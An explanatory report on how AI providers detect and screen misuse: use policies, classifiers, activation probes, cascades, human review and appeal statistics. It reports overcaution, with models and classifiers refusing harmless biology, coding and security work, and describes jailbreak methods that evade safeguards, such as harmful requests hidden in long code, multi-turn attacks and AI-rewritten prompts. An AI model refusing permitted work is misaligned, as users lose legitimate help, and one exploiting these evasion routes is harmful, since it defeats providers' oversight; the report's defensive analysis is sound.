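# Detecting misuse of deployed AI systems and telling it from legitimate use

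## What misuse means and how a provider looks for it

Misuse of an AI system is use that breaks its provider's rules and can harm others. The provider is the company that runs the model and can see or block its traffic, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude or Google for Gemini. Providers publish their rules in a use policy, sometimes called a usage policy or an acceptable-use policy. People often use a model through a deployer, an organisation that builds a product on the provider's model or gives its staff access to it. A bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on Claude is a deployer, and so is a law firm that buys ChatGPT for its lawyers.

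A case counts as misuse only if it involves both rule-breaking and harm. Anthropic may ban an account because its owner opened it from a country the company does not serve, which breaks a rule but need not hurt anyone. Harm is not misuse either if nobody broke a rule. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. If an AI agent deletes files nobody told it to delete, that is a malfunction rather than misuse, however bad the result.

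Most of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve harmless and harmful ends. An administrator can use a password-guessing program to find weak passwords on the company network, and an intruder can use the same program to break in. NIST uses the term more narrowly. Following a 2023 executive order, it defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The definition also covers models that someone could easily modify to be good at such tasks. Because the label describes a model, it doesn't help a provider distinguish between users.

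Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven harm areas: hacking and other cyber operations, scams and fraud, influence operations, surveillance, the development of conventional weapons, biological misuse, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable and novel it had found and warns that they are not typical, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. The report has 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, yet Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a product announcement from the same month, names fraud as its example of a typical form of abuse.

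### Why the text may not settle a case

In an invented example, two people send a chatbot the same request, word for word, and get the same answer. They ask for an email that looks as if it came from a well-known bank, tells customers that the bank has blocked their card, and urges them to log in through a link within 24 hours. One runs security training at a hospital and, with the hospital's permission, will send the email to 300 colleagues to see who clicks. The other will send it to 30,000 strangers and empty the accounts of those who click.

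OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) restates the company's ban on using its models' output for fraud or scams. That rule already correctly forbids what the fraudster is doing and allows what the trainer is doing, so a better rule would not help the provider tell them apart. The provider would need to know who will get the email, whether their employer agreed to it, and where the link leads, and the request contains none of this. Asking the user helps only a little, since the fraudster can type "for staff training" as easily as the trainer can.

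So the evidence has to come from elsewhere, often from what the user does next. The trainer may go on to ask for a page that explains the warning signs to colleagues who clicked, while the fraudster may want help replying to a worried pensioner. Even the revealing request can look more innocuous than the first one. In a fake-lawyer scam that OpenAI broke up, the scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. Occasionally a user states the purpose outright, as when a worker in another scam asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Because single requests can reveal so little, OpenAI (2025) describes its approach as looking at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges.

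### What can happen to one request

When the fraudster submits a request, it goes through the steps below. Most requests go no further than the automatic checks at the start. The steps don't always happen in this order, because some of those checks run while the model is still writing.

Providers train their models to refuse some requests and to answer others only in part. For example, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company wants its models to discuss violence with people who ask for historical or educational reasons, but without giving detailed operational instructions. Refusal is immediate and costs the provider almost nothing. However, NIST warns that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it. A fraudster who is refused also still has an account and can try again.

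A classifier is a program that scores a request, an answer or a whole session for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each for a specific kind of harm. When one gives a high score, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. The provider can also flag the session or account for further action. OpenAI says that ordinary ChatGPT users usually get a warning or a blocked answer, and that it bans them only for egregious behaviour.

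If the email gets through, the provider can still compare it with other traffic in its logs. This is usage analytics, the study of patterns across many sessions and accounts. Five accounts that together request forty fake bank emails in nine languages do not look much like the work of a hospital trainer, even if each email would pass on its own. Anthropic summarises single exchanges, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. It also looks for unusual spikes in activity and checks its own data against outside sources such as industry reports. Some investigations start without a classifier, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the places its leads come from.

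Then a person reviews the case. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They decide whether the user broke the rules or may commit violence, whether the case needs a closer look, or whether they can drop it. The trainer is most likely to be cleared at this stage, because a reviewer can notice the lesson plan three messages further down. Not every company involves a person so soon. Microsoft, which hosts other firms' models on its cloud, by default has AI models review a sample of a customer's suspicious traffic and adds human reviewers where necessary.

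Anthropic may respond to misuse by warning users, suspending them or terminating their access. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

Users can appeal a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. Just over a tenth of appeals succeeded, but that is not the error rate of the bans, because there were only three or four appeals for every hundred bans. A fraudster with many spare accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may give up. The ban total also includes bans for breaches of the terms of service and for use from unsupported regions, so it is not a count of misuse.

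In rare cases the provider makes a referral, which is a report to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI does this when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A fake bank email would be unlikely to meet that test, although Anthropic shares intelligence on some of the larger criminal operations with the authorities.

Separately, US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps suspect images for this purpose even when it has promised a customer to keep nothing else, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. More than four-fifths came from matching uploads against known images.

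### What the provider sees and what the deployer sees

All of this depends on what the provider can see. In its own app, it sees the account, the conversation and the history, but not what happens to the email after the user copies it out. When the request arrives through a deployer's product, the provider sees the text and knows which organisation sent it, but may not know which of that organisation's thousands of users wrote it. The deployer can identify its users, and may have their names, contracts and payment records, but it may never have thought to look for abuse.

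OpenAI tries to close this gap with safety identifiers. The deployer attaches a stable code for the end user to each request, scrambled so that it does not reveal the person's name or email address. The codes are optional. If an organisation leaves them out and its traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, it gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can block only the user responsible. OpenAI has a similar rule for suspicious hacking activity, where one person's behaviour can temporarily cut off a whole organisation. OpenAI says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a user blocked by mistake stays blocked.

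When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the cloud company monitors for abuse instead of the model's developer. For example, Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI does not see the prompts. Approved customers can have Microsoft stop storing their data for abuse monitoring and stop human review. Automated review may continue, and if it finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

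The sharpest conflict is over zero data retention, where the provider does not keep a customer's requests and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms want it because they handle other people's confidential information. But a provider that keeps nothing can only judge each exchange as it happens, and has no logs in which to find the five accounts with their forty emails. Anthropic gave this as its reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days, starting with its model Fable 5. It also cited stolen credentials, since a thief who uses an honest company's account shows up mainly as a change in that account's normal behaviour.

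OpenAI responded in August 2026 with a preview of Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's policy. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content to appeal.

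A month later Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to roll out in phases from the autumn. The logs stay in the customer's cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them and sends flags to the customer's own staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs. This seems sensible for a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen key. It works less well if the customer is the abuser, because the flags then go to the abuser's own staff. The system therefore depends heavily on which customers the provider accepts.

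### Counting the mistakes

Misuse detection can produce false positives, where a classifier or a person flags legitimate use as misuse, and false negatives, where misuse goes unflagged. False positives happen in everyday use. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back into service with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

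Imagine 100 users, 10 of them abusive, and a classifier that flags 20.

| | Abusive users | Legitimate users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 (false positives) | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 users are abusive, and a classifier flags 20 users, 8 of them abusive. The base rate is the share of all users who are abusive, here 10%. Recall is the share of abusive users that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 20, or 40%. A manager who hears only the recall figure might ban all 20 flagged users, including 12 legitimate ones. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because this classifier is right about 86 of the 100 users, while a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 90.

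The provider can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which a result triggers an action. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 8 users flagged, 6 of them abusive. Precision rises to 75% and recall falls to 60%, so 10 fewer honest users face questions and 2 more abusive users go undetected. In real traffic, abuse is probably far rarer than one user in ten, which would lower precision further.

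No provider has this table in full. Reviewers can calculate the precision by checking the 20 flagged users. The 2 users the classifier missed are among the other 80, and the provider can estimate how many such users there are only by testing the classifier on known cases of abuse or searching a sample of accounts that nobody suspected.

### Public threat reports since 2024

Much of what outsiders know about misuse comes from reports that AI companies publish about their own platforms. OpenAI began publishing them in early 2024, and between January and October of that year it disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks (OpenAI, 2024). In February 2025 it published its first scam case, a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT to write romance messages. More reports followed that year, including *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) in June and another in October.

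Anthropic published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found this use of AI in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

These reports have limits, which their publishers partly admit. They can only cover operations that somebody caught, and they offer little evidence of damage. In the case of a fake dating agency, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, which suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify the figure. Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

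A company may also have an interest in the misuse it reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI linked one of the groups to false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. It acknowledged that most of the posts drew little or no response, but argued that the campaign still mattered.

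Google also publishes this kind of report. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated November 16, covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Google's own Gemini.

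## Writing a use policy that can be enforced

A provider can enforce a rule only if it can find out whether someone has broken it. A reviewer can check a ban on sexual content by reading the model's answer, but checking a ban on fraud requires knowing what the user meant to do with the answer. Use policies combine rules about what the model produces, what the output is for, who is asking, and what precautions a deployer must take. Providers have good evidence of whether some of these rules have been broken, and almost none for others.

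### Four kinds of rule and the evidence for each

Rules on what the model produces are the easiest to enforce. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, bans depictions of sex acts regardless of who asks or why. The provider can identify a breach from the output alone, and nearly always has that output, at least while it passes through the provider's systems. But a novelist can break such a rule just as a pornographer can, so it works best for material with almost no legitimate use, such as sexual images of children.

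Rules about a user's purpose are fairer but much harder to apply. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating someone without saying so "in order to deceive", so whether an undisclosed imitation of a politician is a breach or a joke depends on the user's intent. Evidence of intent could be a stated aim, a revealing later request or a complaint from a victim. Often the provider has no such evidence, or gets it only after the harm.

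When a rule depends on who the user is, the provider usually has some evidence, such as payment details and the network address, but users can fake both. Microsoft, for example, does not let US state or local police departments use its AI services for facial recognition. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* excludes companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. To enforce that rule, the provider needs company records, because its logs don't show who owns a customer.

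Some rules require deployers to take precautions, but the provider rarely sees whether they comply. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations on matters such as medical treatment or loans before anyone relies on them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also require human review of high-stakes actions. The logs may show that the model recommended refusing a loan, but not whether a loan officer read the recommendation. A few precautions are easy to check from outside. For example, Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which anyone can check by opening the chatbot. To check the other precautions, the provider has to ask the deployer for records.

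Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. It then switched to monitoring. It now requires prior approval again, but only for some uses, including services that give other people direct access to its models.

Many rules combine these kinds. Anthropic bans compiling a dossier on someone in order to harass, surveil or harm them. A reviewer can see the dossier, but still needs evidence of the purpose.

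### Hacking and surveillance in four policies

The four companies' rules differ in age as well as wording. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the ConductAtlas change tracker *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November. Google last changed its policy in December 2024. Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers dates from April 2025.

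| Company | Hacking | Surveillance | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Finding or exploiting weaknesses "without authorization of the system owner" | Tracking "a person or their property without that person's consent" | Authorised security work; tracking people have agreed to; journalism, within limits; special terms for some governments |
| OpenAI | Breaching another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private information without authorisation | Case by case, for approved partners, including police and intelligence agencies |
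| Google | Content that facilitates spam, "phishing, or malware" | Content that tracks or monitors people "without their consent" | At Google's discretion, for education, documentary work, science, art or substantial public benefit |
| Microsoft | Content that supports "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns" | "Unlawful tracking", and persistent tracking without valid consent | Building and testing safety systems; testing Microsoft's own generative AI within set rules |

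Use policies differ in how clearly they allow security testing, such as when a shop hires a tester to break into its website. Anthropic explicitly allows this, and also allows testing within a bug bounty programme, where a company invites outsiders to find flaws for a reward. OpenAI has no written exception for testers, so the tester would have to argue that a break-in with permission is neither malicious nor abusive. Microsoft bans unlawful attacks and, in its general terms, "unauthorized access", but the shop's permission should take the work outside both bans. If the tester needs malware, Google's policy offers only a discretionary exception.

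Anthropic's wording is the easiest to apply consistently, because a tester can prove permission with a signed contract, whereas a reviewer has to infer malice. But the exception covers only the section on hacking, which Anthropic added in its *Usage Policy Update* (2025). A separate section on fraud bans generating content for phishing (the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money) and makes no exception for training. A strict reviewer could therefore decide that the hospital trainer with the fake bank email broke the policy.

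The policies differ more on surveillance. Suppose a detective with a court order wants a model to map a suspect's movements from old phone records. Anthropic bans this because its rule covers data already collected and explicitly mentions police investigations. However, the company may agree to different terms with a government customer. OpenAI could approve the use after review, but it does not allow even approved customers to conduct mass domestic surveillance. The detective would need an exception under Google's policy because the suspect has not consented. Under Microsoft's policy, the court order probably makes the tracking lawful, but it is unclear whether one analysis of old records counts as persistent tracking without consent.

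Exceptions can be vague too. Anthropic permits journalism unless it serves a purpose that the same section prohibits, such as tracking a person without consent. A reporter who tracks a minister's private flights can't tell from this whether the work is allowed.

### When a deployer's customer breaks the rules

Suppose a company sells an email-writing tool built on an OpenAI model, and one of its 5,000 customers uses the tool to write fake bank emails. OpenAI's standard business contract of May 2025 makes the company responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its customers do through its product. OpenAI can ask the company to suspend the customer and can step in if the company doesn't act promptly. It can also suspend the company itself for violating the contract. If a victim sues OpenAI over the emails, the company has to cover the resulting damages and costs.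 The contract normally caps each side's liability at what the company paid OpenAI over the previous year, but the cap does not apply here.

The other providers assign responsibility in much the same way. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind both the customer and its users to the use policy. Google tells cloud customers not to let their end users break its rules, and Microsoft applies its rules to anyone who gets access through a customer.

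So, between the two companies, the deployer is responsible for what its customer does. This is reasonable, since the deployer accepted the customer and can more easily identify them. But the victim hasn't signed any of these contracts, so the contracts don't limit whom the victim can sue.

It is harder to decide how a provider should treat a deployer that failed to notice misuse. Rules on precautions help with this decision. Microsoft requires deployers to check for fraudulent behaviour when people create accounts and while they use them, to put controls on inputs and outputs, and to give users a way to report abuse. A provider should be more lenient with a deployer that did all this and was still fooled than with one that never looked for misuse.

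The provider still does part of the enforcement. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of the traffic that developers send to Gemini, combined with manual checks. Microsoft changed its terms in May 2026 to cover its use of classifiers on customers' AI traffic, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026). In July it stopped calling customers "solely responsible" for the applications and agents they build. SAMexpert's analysis, *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), argues that this leaves more room for dispute about where Microsoft's template ends and the customer's application begins.

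### Using the rule that is easiest to prove

When a user's purpose is unclear, a provider can check whether the user has broken another rule. Anthropic also prohibits paying with stolen cards, returning after a ban, reselling access without permission and using Claude from a country it does not serve. A reviewer can often confirm these violations from account and connection records without judging the user's purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic used its regional rules to ban accounts that scientists had used for toxin research, without claiming that the scientists meant harm.

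There is a good case for this. The decision is quick, two reviewers will usually reach the same one, and the user gets a reason they can contest with facts, such as proof of address. The provider also avoids accusing a scientist of weapons work on thin evidence. If the possible harm is very large, waiting for proof of purpose could be a terrible mistake.

But banning a user for their location doesn't settle whether their request was misuse. A colleague doing the same experiments in a supported country could continue, while a harmless student in the unsupported one would lose access. If the provider checks locations only when a request looks alarming, the request is the real reason for the ban, and an appeal about the user's address won't deal with that reason. A regional ban also may not last. Anthropic acknowledges that the operator of one reselling platform regained access within days of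 being banned.

The provider should therefore record the regional breach as the reason for the ban and mark the purpose as undecided. If it files the case as confirmed misuse, it will overstate how much misuse it has found and may train its next classifier to treat ordinary toxin research as an offence.

### Turning "do not assist fraud" into a usable rule

OpenAI bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" in a single line, which is fine as a statement of principle. But a reviewer who has only "do not assist fraud" as guidance must decide alone whether a mock scam email written for training counts, and whether a seller who tells a small lie about a used phone is as bad as a scam ring.

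A more usable rule could start by defining the banned use as deceiving people to get money, property, passwords or personal data from them, or preparing to do so. It could then set out tiers of severity, each with an example and a counterexample.

| Tier | What the reviewer must find | Breach | Not a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | The user is already deceiving a real person | A user pastes a victim's messages and asks how to get a second payment | The victim's daughter pastes the same messages and asks how to get the money back |
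| Serious | The material is ready to use, and something besides the material points to fraud | A user wants a fake bank email and a login page that saves the passwords people enter | A user wants the same email and a page that saves nothing and tells staff they have failed a test |
| Minor | A single deception with a small possible loss | A seller asks for an advert that describes a cracked phone as undamaged | A seller asks for a more attractive advert that mentions the crack |

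The cases in each pair are nearly the same, so reviewers can learn what to look for from the difference between them. The fake bank email on its own appears in neither column because its text doesn't show whether the request is misuse. Reviewers should not clear a user just for saying the email is for training, or treat a missing permission letter as proof of fraud, since few honest users would think to upload one.

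Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies a similar method to AI agents. It gives examples of forbidden uses, such as tracking people's online activities without notification or consent, and Anthropic says it will add more. These examples help honest users comply, but they also show fraudsters where the limits are. A sensible compromise is to publish the rule and examples but keep the signals that trigger a flag secret.

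### Testing the rule with two reviewers

Before the rule takes effect, two reviewers can judge the same 100 past cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they produce these results:

| | Reviewer B: breach | Reviewer B: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: breach | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Reviewer A: no breach | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree in 70 cases, which sounds respectable. But each of them says "breach" 55% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Both would say "breach" in 0.55 × 0.55 of cases, about 30%, and "no breach" in 0.45 × 0.45, about 20%. Together that makes 50.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers have got from chance towards perfect agreement:

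kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With a kappa of 0.39, the outcome for many users depends on which reviewer handles the case. Of the 55 users whom one reviewer would find in breach, the other would clear 15. The provider should not let a single reviewer ban people under this rule yet.

Each reviewer was the stricter one in 15 of the 30 disputed cases, so they are probably reading the rule differently or guessing when the evidence is insufficient. If reviewer A had said "breach" in all 30, A would be consistently stricter, and some joint training might fix the problem.

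To find out which, someone has to read the 30 cases, and whoever approves the policy should see them too. Suppose that in 18 of them the user claimed to have permission, and the reviewers disagreed about whether to believe it. The rule then has a gap, which a sentence on what counts as support for such a claim could close. If the reviewers then agreed on all 18, calling 6 of them breaches, kappa would rise to 0.76. Suppose also that the logs for the other 12 don't show the user's purpose. Better wording can't help with those, and reviewers forced to answer yes or no would be mostly guessing, so they need a third answer, "cannot tell".

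The retest should use new cases, because the reviewers will remember the old ones. It should also keep roughly the same mix of breaches and innocent use, because kappa is sensitive to that mix. If both reviewers had said "breach" in only 5 cases and "no breach" in 65, they would still have agreed 70% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.06.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the rule is right. Two reviewers who treat every fake bank email as fraud will agree perfectly on those emails, but they will be wrong about every hospital trainer who uses one to teach staff about phishing.

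## Screening requests and answers as they are produced

A provider's automatic checks have to screen many requests every second while users wait, including cases such as a fake bank email that two human reviewers can still disagree about after ten minutes. Providers train the model to refuse, run classifiers on the request, the answer or both together, and compare images with a list of known illegal ones. They also use probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text. These checks differ a lot in cost and in the mistakes they make, and large providers combine several.

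### Training the model to refuse

The provider starts by collecting requests and deciding whether the model should help fully, help partially or refuse each one. The requests usually include jailbreaks, which are worded to make a model do what it was trained not to do, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model then writes answers, a grader scores them against the provider's policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

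A model that refuses misuse itself needs no separate screening program, and it can take the whole conversation into account. But the same model judges the request and answers it, so a jailbreak that works on the model also defeats the check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of mistake, failing to stop harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. In biology, Astra handled 99.8% of the most dangerous requests safely, up from 94.3%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

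SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra together with its other safeguards. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

A provider can limit this damage by training a model to have more than one refusal boundary. Astra has a stricter setting in which it refuses most dual-use security work, and OpenAI switches it on for accounts it considers higher risk. Even so, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users before the launch that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

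### Reading the request, the answer or both

A classifier that screens requests is usually a language model much smaller than the one it protects. It scores the incoming text, and if the score is above the threshold, the provider can act before the user sees any of the answer. This requires one pass through a small model and adds little delay. But the classifier has to predict what the answer will contain from the request alone. It may flag a student who asks how a famous data breach worked, and it may miss a bland question that leads to a dangerous answer.

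A classifier on the answer scores the text in small batches as the model writes it. It can detect whether the model helped, so it need not flag a refusal of a harmful request. But it must run until the answer ends, and the provider must either hold back each batch until it is scored or risk showing the user part of a harmful answer. The opening of a harmful answer also often looks the same as the opening of a harmless one.

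*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which combined the two. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. For example, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic used language models to generate training examples from these rules, so it could update the classifiers by changing the rules and generating new examples.

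According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When it offered outsiders a reward for breaking the system, they found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the estimate is rather imprecise.

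Because each classifier judged only the request or only the answer, attackers could get past the system with exchanges in which neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a single exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It reads the request first, then judges each new part of the answer in the context of that request.

Paid attackers tested it with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one, so the rate per attempt fell by more than half. The new safeguards used 50% more computing power because a larger classifier had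 to read the answers.

Screening a request together with its answer helps when the meaning of one depends on the other. It cannot tell a hospital trainer from a fraudster if their exchanges with the system are identical.

### Matching known illegal images

For images of child sexual abuse, providers can use a simpler method. Child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images that people have confirmed as illegal. When a user uploads a picture, a program shrinks it to a standard size, turns its pattern of light and dark into a short string of numbers, and compares that string with the list. The provider doesn't need to hold the illegal images.

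A cryptographic hash of an image changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the image, so the provider has to decide how close a match must be. Both take a tiny fraction of the computing a language model needs, and the user notices no delay.

False positives are rare but can happen if two pictures have similar fingerprints or someone listed a legal image by mistake, so a person should check doubtful matches. A bigger limitation is that the method cannot recognise new images, including those an AI model has just generated. To detect these, the provider needs a classifier that analyses the content of the picture, but it will make more mistakes.

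### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers, and normally discards them after use. A probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

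score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To find w and b, researchers run thousands of labelled exchanges through the model and adjust both until harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones score low.

A probe adds little computation because it reuses representations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the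 main model.

Only someone with access to a model's internals can run a probe, so a deployer that uses the model through its provider can't add probes. OpenAI also has to train its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

A single odd word can briefly raise a probe's score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on the average over 16 tokens. Their probe still flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did. But it tended to make different mistakes, and averaging the scores of a probe and a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

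Long inputs cause another problem, which Google DeepMind encountered when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly with short prompts, then tested them on a much wider range of prompts. They applied the probes only to the requests, not to Gemini's answers. In one test, they hid a harmful request in a huge amount of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

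A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs, because a few dozen suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The researchers' preferred probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which cut the misses to 3%. Using the highest score can cause more false alarms, though, because a longer input has more chances to trigger one. Another of their designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs.

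They compared the preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to read each request and classify it:

| Test | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless short coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long inputs flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
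| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by another AI model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run and flags about half as many innocent security questions, but it misses about twice as many deliberately disguised attacks. This makes it suitable as a first check on all traffic, but not as the only check. Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

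### Passing only doubtful cases to a costlier check

A cascade gets most of the benefit of an expensive check without running it on everything. A cheap check looks at all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a better one. Its cost is roughly

cost = cheap check + (share passed on × expensive check)

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, a cheap classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to an expensive one. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one, so the cascade cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) as much as running the expensive classifier on everything, and most of that was spent on the cheap classifier. They then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The total fell to about 5.5% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything, or about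 an eighth of the first cascade's cost.

Many false positives are acceptable in the first check because the user never notices them. But any harmful exchange the first check misses never reaches the second. If the first check catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches only 85.5%. So the provider should set the first threshold low and use the second check to filter out the false positives.

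In Anthropic's final version, the probe watches every exchange, and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reads the ones that score above the threshold. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with their earlier designs:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
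|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system costs roughly 1% as much to run as the model itself, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The evidence that the final system is also harder to beat is weaker. The rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7. If the attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts working outside the reward programme found some for the cascade of two classifiers, after considerable effort and with automated tools.

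Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from the 0.38% it reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their version of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and compared with that figure the fall is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The 0.05% is also not exactly a false-positive rate, because it counts all refused queries, some of which may have been real misuse.

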